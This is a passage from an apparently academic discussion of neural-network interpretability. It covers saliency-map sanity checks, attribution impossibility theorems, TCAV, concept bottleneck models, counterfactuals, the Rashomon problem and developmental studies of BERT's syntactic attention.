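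An attribution should at least depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by destroying that learning and checking whether the saliency maps changed. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images.

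Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, failed the weight test because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines the objects in any picture.

After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values had stopped correlating with the original map's almost as soon as randomisation began. The outline remains partly because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get large numbers whatever the network has learned. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake a map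 from a randomised network for a real explanation.

Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed along with plain gradients. The checks are still used, however. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a new method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the network's last three layers were randomized, which would have counted as a clear failure in 2018. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that randomizing the weights changed the maps of newer and larger networks moderately or strongly, but that scrambling the input's pixels changed most gradient-based maps only slightly.

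An attribution map that changes when the network's weights change depends on the network, but it may still highlight the wrong features. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that the map is accurate.

### Impossibility theorems

Even methods that satisfy the axioms can give the same attribution to models that respond in opposite ways to a change in input. If a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness forces the attribution to equal $F(1) - F(0)$. Two models that both score 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual value therefore both get an attribution of 0.5. But if the first model's score is still rising at 1, while the second's peaked earlier and is falling, increasing the input slightly would raise the first score and lower the second. The plain gradient would show this difference.

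Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this happens with any number of features. Choose any behaviour near the input and any attribution. If the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, it contains a model with both. It follows that no rule can reliably tell one local behaviour from another by looking only at an attribution that is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are:

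$$\text{lowest true-positive rate} \le \text{highest false-positive rate}$$

The rates cover all models with the behaviour one is looking for and all models with the alternative. Flipping a coin does equally well.

This is a worst-case result, and real training might never produce the awkward models. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. They tested how well each method could be used to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, where the networks may have been simple, but no method beat guessing by much on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

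People do try to answer these questions with attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. In general, that inference is invalid. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, which always works but can be slow. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% success and no false alarms, whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark.

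Since then, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, have proved a different limit and checked the proof in Lean. When two features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. This is because equally good models can rely on the two features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to the next. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Averaging over 25 or more models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but it meant reporting some features as tied.

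"Snow" and "light area at the bottom" were correlated in the wolf photographs, so a retrained classifier might well have relied on the other feature. That matters to anyone who wants to learn about wolves from the attributions, but not to someone who only wants to understand one particular classifier, because the ranking should change if the classifier relies on a different feature.

These doubts remain even when methods agree. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to give similar attributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, integrated gradients and a related method to the features of a sparse autoencoder. In one part of the experiment, the three methods' rankings of the features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with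 the effects of intervening on those features. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one task.

One problem is that covering a feature produces inputs unlike anything in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address this during training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, so masking a word to measure its contribution gives the model a familiar kind of input. This makes the measurement more meaningful, but it still only identifies which words mattered, not what the model took from them.

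### Scoring concepts instead of pixels

TCAV replaces the pixels with concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the procedure for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra":

1. An analyst trains a linear probe at one layer to separate photographs of striped things from random photographs. The probe's direction is the concept activation vector $v$.
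2. For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, with activation $h(x)$, the analyst calculates how fast the zebra score $F$ would rise if the activation moved along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla F(h(x)) \cdot v$$

3. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is above zero.

A score near 1 means the concept mostly raises the class score, a score near 0 means it mostly lowers the class score, and a score of 0.5 means it does neither consistently. Any set of photographs, even a random one, will produce a vector. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and rejects the concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

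TCAV could distinguish the two wolf networks. The analyst would collect winter scenes with little white in them and white textures unrelated to winter. Kim and colleagues also describe a relative version for closely related concepts, in which the probe separates the two sets of examples. The winter network's score should rise in one direction along the resulting vector, and the other network's score should rise in the opposite direction.

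"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" introduced TCAV, which measures how much a chosen concept affects a network's predictions. The paper tested it on networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. In some training sets, many of the captions were wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each one relied on the image, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people recruited online then looked at saliency maps for some of the same networks and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

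The method was also useful for examining a network that graded eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network's mild grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

The analyst has to supply the concepts because nothing in the network is labeled. This lets her test an idea that nobody considered during training, sometimes with only 30 pictures from a search engine. But like any probe, TCAV can't find a concept she hasn't thought of, and the vector that represents a concept depends on her examples.

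TCAV can give a high score to a concept that doesn't affect a model's output. In the small wolf classifier with two-number activations, the output depends on the first number (snow) but not the second (muzzle), so the gradient is always (1, 0). A perfect muzzle vector, (0, 1), gives a sensitivity of zero. But if the analyst's muzzle photographs contain slightly more snow than the others, the vector might come out as (0.01, 1), which gives a sensitivity of 0.01 for every photograph. Because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, the muzzle scores 1, the same as snow. Repeating the procedure with new random photographs won't help if the extra snow is in the muzzle photographs.

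*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the usual probe-based concept vectors can give arbitrary TCAV scores, and that vectors fitted to the pattern of the concept's activations did better in a controlled test. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's vector may be inconsistent across layers, mix in other concepts, or depend on where the concept appears in the image.

### Finding the concepts automatically

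In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) tried to find concepts without relying on a list from the analyst. Their method, ACE, cuts about 50 photographs of one class into segments of several sizes and groups the segments that have similar activations. It treats each group as a concept and calculates its TCAV score. For a standard image classifier, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training pictures the researchers checked, 48 contained a jersey.

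People still have to name the groups. When 30 participants described each group in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. Segments also suit a concept like a jersey, which is a piece of a picture, better than one like "winter", which may not be.

Many similar methods have followed, most with their own test of faithfulness. In a 2026 paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Kumar and Ahuja began by examining these tests. They built an explanation that was faithful by construction, taking the concepts and their importances straight from the weights of a network's last layer. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts too. One earlier test still gave a perfect score when the importances were random. Another scored the completely random explanation as more faithful than the perfect one.

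Their own test takes the explanation at its word. It multiplies the strength $p_k$ of each concept by the concept's stated importance $\alpha_{ik}$ for class $i$, adds up the results, and compares the total with the network's real score for that class:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_k$$

The error, measured after converting the scores to probabilities, ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The perfect explanation had an error of 0, the one with random importances 0.862, and the fully random one 0.883.

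The researchers tested seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a network that sorts photographs of objects. The errors ranged from 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.932, which is worse than random. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's reconstruction was off by 3.67 years on average, and the only other method they could apply was off by 32.6 years. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One likely reason is that most find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class, so the concepts describe other pictures badly.

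The standard is strict because an explanation must reproduce the scores for every class, not just the winning one. The autoencoder's explanation picked the same top label as the network 99.2% of the time, which might satisfy someone who only wants to know why a picture got its label. But another method reached 98.9% with an error of 0.628, and random importances reached 97.5%, so agreement on the top label is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network. The test covers only the last layer, where the network's own calculation is a weighted sum. It did not include TCAV, which scores one concept at a time and was not designed to reproduce the output. Adding more concepts helped only some methods, and a long list is harder for people to use.

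### When "where" is enough

Attribution takes little computation or preparation. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, and it requires no example photographs or changes to the network. Attribution can also draw attention to a cue that a user had not thought to test. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, highlighted photographs drew many students' attention to snow.

That success contrasts with the 52% in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which also concerned location because the caption and the object were in different parts of the picture. The two studies used different attribution methods and different participants, and the wolf photographs had large highlighted regions instead of scattered pixels, which may have made them easier to read. Attribution can reveal a spurious cue, but a map that shows none is poor evidence that the network doesn't rely on one.

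Some users need only a location. A radiologist who sees that the highlighted region is a hospital's watermark knows enough to distrust the output, whether the network recognises the letters or just a bright rectangle. An engineer can then test the suspicion directly by covering the watermark and running the network again, which takes seconds.

Some people need more than feature attribution provides. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which change would help, and SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at this. A biologist who hopes a network has discovered something in pictures of cells may learn from the highlighted regions which part of the cell to study, but she will still have to work out what the network detected there.

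## Whether an explanation must say which concepts were learned

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive", and an attribution method highlights the car. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that the model might be responding to cars, to red things or to sporty things. Someone who sees only the highlighted pixels can't tell how the model would label a red tractor or a grey sports car.

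The example suggests a general argument:

1. An explanation of a model's output must support predictions about what the model would do in changed cases.
2. What the model would do in changed cases depends on the categories it uses.
3. An explanation that does not identify those categories cannot support those predictions.
4. Therefore, an explanation that does not identify the categories fails.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3, and premise 2 is the reason for believing premise 3.

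### Predictions about changed cases

Premise 1 comes from Woodward's idea that an explanation should answer what-if questions. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating three kinds: "What if I see?", "What if I do?" and "What if I had done?" They argue that a network trained on labelled data can be used to answer only the first, because it has learned associations and not causes. That seems right for questions about the world, since the wolf classifier can't show what would happen to wolves if the snow melted. But premise 1 is about the classifier itself, and anyone can find out what it would do without the snow by editing the snow out of the photograph and running the classifier again.

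Scientists sometimes rely on a model without being able to answer such questions. The Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world, released its 2019 image of a black hole two years after collecting the data, and an image from its 2018 data did not appear until 2024. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but people can't follow how a large network turns sparse, noisy measurements into a picture. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can still establish that such a method is reliable, as long as other methods provide independent checks. They are more worried about simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because errors in those simulations could carry over into networks that depend on them.

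This shows only that people can often manage without an explanation, so an explanation may still have to answer what-if questions. But Premise 1 is too demanding, because only a complete description of the model would cover every changed case. A more reasonable version requires predictions only about the changed cases that matter to the person asking.

### Do a model's outputs depend on categories?

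Premise 2 is trivially true if any set of inputs counts as a category. All the photographs that a classifier would label "wolf" form such a set, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict the classifier's next output. The premise is more interesting if it means that the model treats some cases alike because they produce the same internal state. This is false of LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, which has a separate entry for every time. If a network has memorised its answers, a good explanation should describe the memorisation instead of a category.

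Premise 2 seems right for networks that generalise, and it doesn't require them to have concepts in any demanding sense. One of Boge's functional concept proxies would be enough. If the wolf classifier has a proxy for winter that also responds to white sand, that affects how it classifies a husky on a beach.

The name of an output label doesn't identify the category the model has learned. In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) note that a set of pictures labelled "kitchen" could also represent "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". To rule out these alternatives, the set would have to include outdoor kitchens as well as indoor ones, in different shapes and materials, under different lighting and from different angles.

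### Not knowing how and not knowing what

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge distinguishes two ways in which a network can be opaque. People may not know how it produces its output, which is also true of complex computer simulations. They may also not know which information it extracts from the data. Boge thinks this second kind of opacity is special to AI. Doboszewski and Elder give his original terms, "h-opacity" for how a network learns and "w-opacity" for what it learns.

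We can reduce either kind without reducing the other. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and the correct output during training. Their inputs were patterns of dots on a sphere, which could have stood for almost anything, so the results were only about how the network learned.

By contrast, Chang and colleagues' particle-physics experiment tested the effect of erasing physical quantities from the data without examining the network's weights. In one scenario, erasing the new particle's mass left the network performing better than chance, but also erasing a quantity related to the angles at which other particles flew off reduced its performance to chance. Boge concludes that the network must have discovered the relevant quantities for itself. A safer conclusion is that it used information associated with them, because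 erasing the mass also erases anything that closely tracks it.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) instead distinguishes not understanding the function a network has learned from not understanding the learning process. What a network has learned, in Boge's sense, mostly concerns the function.

The distinction gives premise 3 some support. A full record of the arithmetic behind the label for the red sports car would show how the model reached it, but a person reading the record still wouldn't know whether to expect the same label for a red tractor. A computer could calculate the tractor's label from the weights, but it would be running the model rather than understanding an explanation of it.

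### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the actual input, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance, the explanation is the input

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Suppose a lender's model adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of pounds, subtracts 3 for every missed payment, and approves the loan if the total is at least 50. An applicant with an income of £40,000, savings of £2,000 and one missed payment scores 40 + 4 − 3 = 41. She would have got the loan with an income of £49,000 or savings of £6,500. Either fact gives her something to aim for, even if she knows nothing about the model's internal categories. This looks like a counterexample to premise 3.

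But the advice relies on a category that already has a name, "savings", which is one of the model's inputs. Suppose the applicant borrows £4,500 from her sister for a day and applies again. This will work if "savings" means her balance on the day she applies, but not if it means her average balance over the past year. She has to know which of these categories the model uses to know which ways of raising her savings would help.

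Pixels do not have such names. The smallest change to an image that switches a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon" may be noise that nobody can see, which satisfies the formula but explains nothing to a person. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, therefore uses the model's uncertainty to look for counterfactuals that are realistic and unambiguous. If a model is very uncertain about an altered picture of a handwritten digit, the picture probably looks unlike a real digit or could be read as either of two digits.

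A realistic counterfactual still shows the effect of only one change. If a classifier's label switches from "wolf" to "husky" when an editor replaces snow with grass, the category it responds to could be snow, whiteness or winter. Further edits with white sand, dirty snow and a frosty forest would narrow it down. Enough well-chosen examples could let someone predict the classifier's outputs without naming the category. Premise 3 is therefore false if "identify" means "name", and plausible only if a category can also be identified by examples.

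### Different people need different explanations

Marconato and colleagues argue that whether a concept is interpretable depends on who receives the explanation. In their example, a doctor may need the term "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but the word means nothing to most patients. Holmberg and colleagues similarly adopt a definition in which explanation always involves someone explaining something to someone.

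The audience affects an explanation's wording more than its accuracy. An explanation for a patient might mention abnormal cells in the lining of an organ. This is less precise than the explanation for a doctor, but it has to describe the same finding. If the model had actually responded to a mark that the hospital puts on its scans, both explanations would be wrong.

Some people don't need to know the category. For example, if a radiologist rejects an output because it depends on a hospital's watermark, the only changed case that matters to her is the same scan without the watermark. The argument's conclusion is therefore false for her, although it holds for an engineer who wants to know which other marks would cause the same problem.

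Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that more transparency about a model's inferences is necessary when mistakes would be more harmful, even if researchers' interests stay the same. An explanation such as "the model responds to something in this corner of the image" may be enough for sorting holiday photographs but not for deciding who gets surgery.

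### The Rashomon problem

The argument's reference to "the categories" a model uses implies that there is only one correct list. But several different models or explanations can fit equally well. Machine-learning researchers name such cases after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

One version concerns a single model. Suppose a classifier computes two numbers from a photograph, $a$ for snow on the ground and $b$ for a grey sky, and its score for "wolf" is $2a + 2b$. We could equally describe it with two other numbers:

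$$u = a + b, \qquad v = a - b, \qquad \text{score} = 2u + 0v$$

Here $u$ is how wintry the scene is overall, and $v$ is how much the snow exceeds the greyness of the sky. In the first description, the classifier uses two concepts equally, while in the second it uses one and ignores the other. For a photograph with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, both descriptions give a score of 8. If we remove the snow, so that $a = 0$, then $u = 1$ and $v = -1$, and both give a score of 2. Because the two descriptions give the same score for any photograph, we can't distinguish them by changing the photograph.

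Descriptions that make the same predictions about every changed case are equally good explanations under the working definition, so convenience is the only reason to choose between them. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple step in one explanation and a process involving ion channels in another. If two descriptions make different predictions about a changed case, researchers can test that case. The argument should therefore require only that an explanation identify a set of categories that gives the right predictions, even if other sets do too.

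The other version arises when comparing models. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with the same performance can have arbitrarily different internals, and that two equally accurate models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. As with rankings of correlated features, this is a problem for a scientist who hopes to learn about the world from a network's categories, but not for the rejected applicant, who only wants to know about the model that rejected her.

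### Teaching chess concepts from AlphaZero

Boge warns with his Actually Smart Hans problem that a network may succeed by using a regularity for which people have no concept. A category based on such a regularity would have no usual name for an explanation to give.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, is a good place to look for such categories because it did not learn from human games. Schut extracted new concepts from it and taught them to chess experts. Her general procedure has four stages:

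1. Decide what the explanation needs to be like.
2. Locate concepts in the network.
3. Verify that they influence the network's behaviour.
4. Translate them into a form that people can use.

The third stage corresponds to Freiesleben's functional-role condition, so a pattern that a probe can read but AlphaZero never uses would not pass.

For the chess study, Schut assembled sets of positions, chose which layers of the network to search, and found candidate concepts by convex optimisation, a mathematical search in which any solution that is best locally is also best overall. She then looked for concepts that were meaningful and new. The human evaluation, which involved grandmasters, included puzzles based on the concepts.

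Chess puzzles can convey a concept without words. The player sees several positions, each with a strong move, and has to work out what they have in common. Chess players learn much of what they know this way. If a player then finds the right moves in new positions that involve the same concept, she has learned something she can apply, even if neither she nor the researcher can name it.

A player might do better only because she has practiced or learned to expect unusual moves from AlphaZero. A comparison with players who studied unrelated positions would help to rule this out. As in the kitchen problem, any set of positions also fits several concepts, so the player may have learned one that only partly overlaps with AlphaZero's. Achille and Soatto argue more generally that a network can communicate what it has understood only through continued interaction and checking. New words for machine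 concepts might make this easier, but people would still need examples to learn what the words meant.

### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of looking for categories after training, engineers can choose them beforehand. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first uses the input $x$ to calculate a score for each concept on a fixed list, and then calculates the output $y$ from those scores alone:

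$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

Training needs examples labeled with both the concepts and the final answer. A loss for each trains the model to predict both. If $\psi$ is a weighted sum, users can see how much each concept contributed to the output. They can also correct a concept score and see how the output changes.

It might seem that such a model can use only the concepts on the list. However, a score can carry information about something else, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a bottleneck for wolves and huskies has a single concept, "long muzzle", and the model labels an animal "wolf" if the score is above 0.8:

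| Photograph | Long muzzle? | "Long muzzle" score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | yes | 0.9 | wolf |
| Wolf on grass | yes | 0.7 | husky |
| Husky in snow | no | 0.3 | husky |
| Husky on grass | no | 0.1 | husky |

If we count any score above 0.5 as "yes", the model is right about every muzzle. But snow adds 0.2 to the score, which decides whether a long-muzzled animal counts as a wolf. An explanation that the second animal is a husky "because its muzzle score is only 0.7" would be arithmetically correct but misleading. Marconato and colleagues warn that concept accuracy, the usual measure of whether concepts match their labels, can miss leakage in this way.

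They relate leakage to a lack of "disentanglement". Roughly, a score is disentangled if it depends on only one property of the input, so that it stays the same when everything else changes. If $M$ is the score, $G$ the property it should represent and $R$ everything else, we can measure the failure as

$$D\big(p(M \mid do(G = g)),\ p(M \mid do(G = g, R = r))\big)$$

where $do$ means setting a property deliberately and $D$ is the difference between the two distributions. If half of the photographs contain snow, the average score for long-muzzled animals is 0.8. When we also add snow to every photograph, it rises to 0.9. The difference of 0.1 is leakage.

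Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but it would also discard the model's uncertainty about the muzzle. Disentanglement alone doesn't make a score interpretable, because the score might depend on a single property that the user doesn't recognise, or have a familiar name that she understands differently. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require the model's concepts to align with those of the particular user.

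### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues built a much larger version of the bottleneck into their language model, Steerling-8B. They divided 6.6 million documents into about 44 million short chunks and had another language model tag each chunk with words or phrases. They grouped the tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 named concepts. They then trained a separate model to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

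Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the main network and the final step that scores possible tokens. It splits the main network's activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum for a much larger number of unnamed ones. Whatever remains is $\varepsilon$. If $W_y$ holds the final weights for token $y$, that token's score is

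$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

This lets researchers calculate exactly how much each named concept added to the score and predict how much the score would change if they strengthened or weakened that concept.

The concept module seems to reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without it across a roughly thousandfold range of computation, and found a small loss in performance that didn't grow with scale. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't separate the module's effect from the effect of less training computation, so the comparison with and without the module is better evidence.

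Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training meets five conditions:

- The concepts take part in calculating the output.
- The explanation correctly predicts the effects of changing them.
- The changes resemble ones the model met in training.
- The descriptions of the concepts are accurate.
- The concepts account for at least a stated share of the output.

They stress that this guarantee covers particular questions, not every neuron. The first two conditions follow from the design of the concept module, but the accuracy of the descriptions is a separate question. They give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The arithmetic would still correctly predict the effect of changing that concept, but the label would be incomplete.

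### Does naming concepts in advance settle the question?

The exact sum in Steerling-8B is limited evidence about its concepts. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever is left over, the three parts would add up to $h$ even if someone shuffled all the names. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the split could be exact but uninformative if the model relied mostly on the remainder, so they randomly drop the remainder during training. This encourages the model to rely more on the named and unnamed concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the names are right.

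The training labels also leave room for error. A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, usually about 150 tokens long, but not where. If $k_{c,t}$ is the model's probability for concept $c$ at token $t$, training uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the chunk has a probability of 0.75. The model can do well on this measure by responding to a word that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a variable called "sports" might respond mainly to "stadium", and so also respond to a text about a rock concert in a stadium.

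Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognised the concepts in their library. Nine people looked at words strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without seeing the concept's name. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that the words were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test with 34 concepts, people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or lower.

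This is good evidence that the names suit the texts, but it is not direct evidence that the corresponding variables in Steerling-8B represent what the names describe, because the words came from the labelled texts and not from the model. To check the model itself, the researchers use another language model to judge whether the words associated with a concept, such as those that become more likely when they amplify the concept, match its name.

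Madsen and colleagues also suggest that fixing the list of concepts helps with the Rashomon problem, because explanations from every model trained this way use the same vocabulary. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but two training runs could still give "sports" different weights for the same text, or encode different extra information in that concept.

Even if all the names were accurate, they would cover only the last step of the calculation. The main network, a large neural network like any other, computes $h$ before the concept module splits it up. Someone who learns that "sports" raised the score for "goal" still doesn't know why the network detected sports in that sentence. A second explanation would have to identify the categories the network used to detect sports.

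Naming a concept in advance gives researchers a hypothesis about what the model has learned that they can easily test. For a variable named "sports", they can change the players' gender in a text but keep the sport the same, or replace a football match with a concert in the same stadium. If the variable stays the same in the first case and changes in the second, they have reason to trust the name for similar texts. Achille and Soatto argue that an outside observer generally can't establish in a finite time that a network has understood a concept, so researchers have to keep checking as people use the model on new kinds of text.

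## Whether an explanation must say how the concepts were learned

Ribeiro and colleagues knew that their wolf classifier relied on snow, and they knew how it had learned to do so because they had chosen the 20 training photographs themselves. Researchers rarely know both. They may find a direction for snow in a trained network, and show that it affects the output, without knowing what in the training produced it.

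### Mechanism and origin

The question "Why 'wolf'?" can have two different foils:

- **Mechanism.** Why did the classifier output "wolf" rather than "husky" for this photograph? Because the photograph shows snow, and snow raises the score for "wolf".
- **Origin.** Why does the classifier rely on snow rather than on the muzzle? Because every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow and no husky did. A full answer would also say why training favoured snow over muzzles, perhaps because snow covers more of the picture.

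An account of the mechanism predicts what would happen with a different photograph, while an account of the origin predicts what would happen with a different training set. People who ask for an explanation of a particular output are normally asking about the mechanism, but an engineer who wants the next classifier to avoid the same mistake is asking about the origin.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI should ask why a model developed a behaviour. They accept that knowing why a model gave a certain output for a certain input is useful, for instance to a company that has to vouch for its product. But that explanation covers one set of weights, whereas an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces.

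Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structures form. Researchers apply probes and similar tools to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. According to Barez and colleagues, the field's central claim is that many properties that are hard to analyse in a single checkpoint are easier to understand by looking at how they developed. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the finished model to a mature organism being dissected, and the developmental approach to embryology.

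### Saphra's case against studying only the finished model

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that it is hard to tell a pleasing story about a network from a useful analysis without knowing how the network developed.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses an example from biology. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings unique to each female. These help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. European scientists had mistaken the markings for camouflage. Part of the evidence is historical. When a species that hosts such parasites spreads to an island without them, its eggs gradually lose their intricate markings.

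People can misinterpret a structure inside a network in a similar way. It may be a side effect of training that never had a function, or it may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Neurons that specialise in one class of image seem to be vestigial, and networks can perform better without them. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Ranadive and colleagues that traced these neurons to an early stage of training.

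Ablation seems the obvious way to find such leftovers, but Saphra warns that it can mislead if the rest of the network has adapted to them. Suppose a wolf classifier computes a number $s$ for snow and a number $q$ for grey sky. The grey sky helped early in training, but a later layer has since learned to compute $q$ again and subtract it:

$$\text{score} = 2s + q - q$$

With $s = 1$ and $q = 3$, the score is 2, and the classifier outputs "wolf" because the score is above zero. Ablating only the first $q$ lowers the score to $2 - 3 = -1$, which changes the output to "husky". A researcher might conclude that the classifier relies on grey skies, but ablating both copies of $q$ would leave the score at 2.

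Saphra accepts that some claims about a model can be supported without explaining how it learned. She thinks the finished model is enough to show, for example, that a neuron activates when some property is present.

### Suppressing a structure during training

Saphra's main example is BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. BERT has attention heads, components that set how much the network draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. Some heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. Saphra and her co-authors call this syntactic attention structure.

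Earlier researchers had found the structure in finished models and shown that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others. But Saphra reports that, across 25 independently trained models, the strength of the structure did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues therefore followed BERT through training. About 20,000 steps in, the structure appeared abruptly and the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the model's score jumped on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair.

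The team then interfered with the structure by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for masked words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between two linked words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words and so suppresses the structure, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

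| Syntactic attention structure | Loss on masked words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Promoting the structure during training made it appear earlier, along with the jump in grammatical ability, and suppressing it throughout training prevented both. These results are much better evidence that the two are linked than the observation that finished models have the structure and also handle grammar.

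The researchers conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, which slightly overstates the result. An accuracy of 67% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty also discourages the model from attending to grammatically relevant words at all, so some of the damage may come from missing information rather than the lack of specialised heads.

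The effect of suppression also depended on when it ended, which nobody could have learned from a finished model. Brief suppression slightly improved the model, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. With the structure suppressed, the model began to shift to an alternative strategy at around 6,000 steps. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during that shift, and after longer suppression the abrupt rise in the structure never came back.

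### Life histories of features

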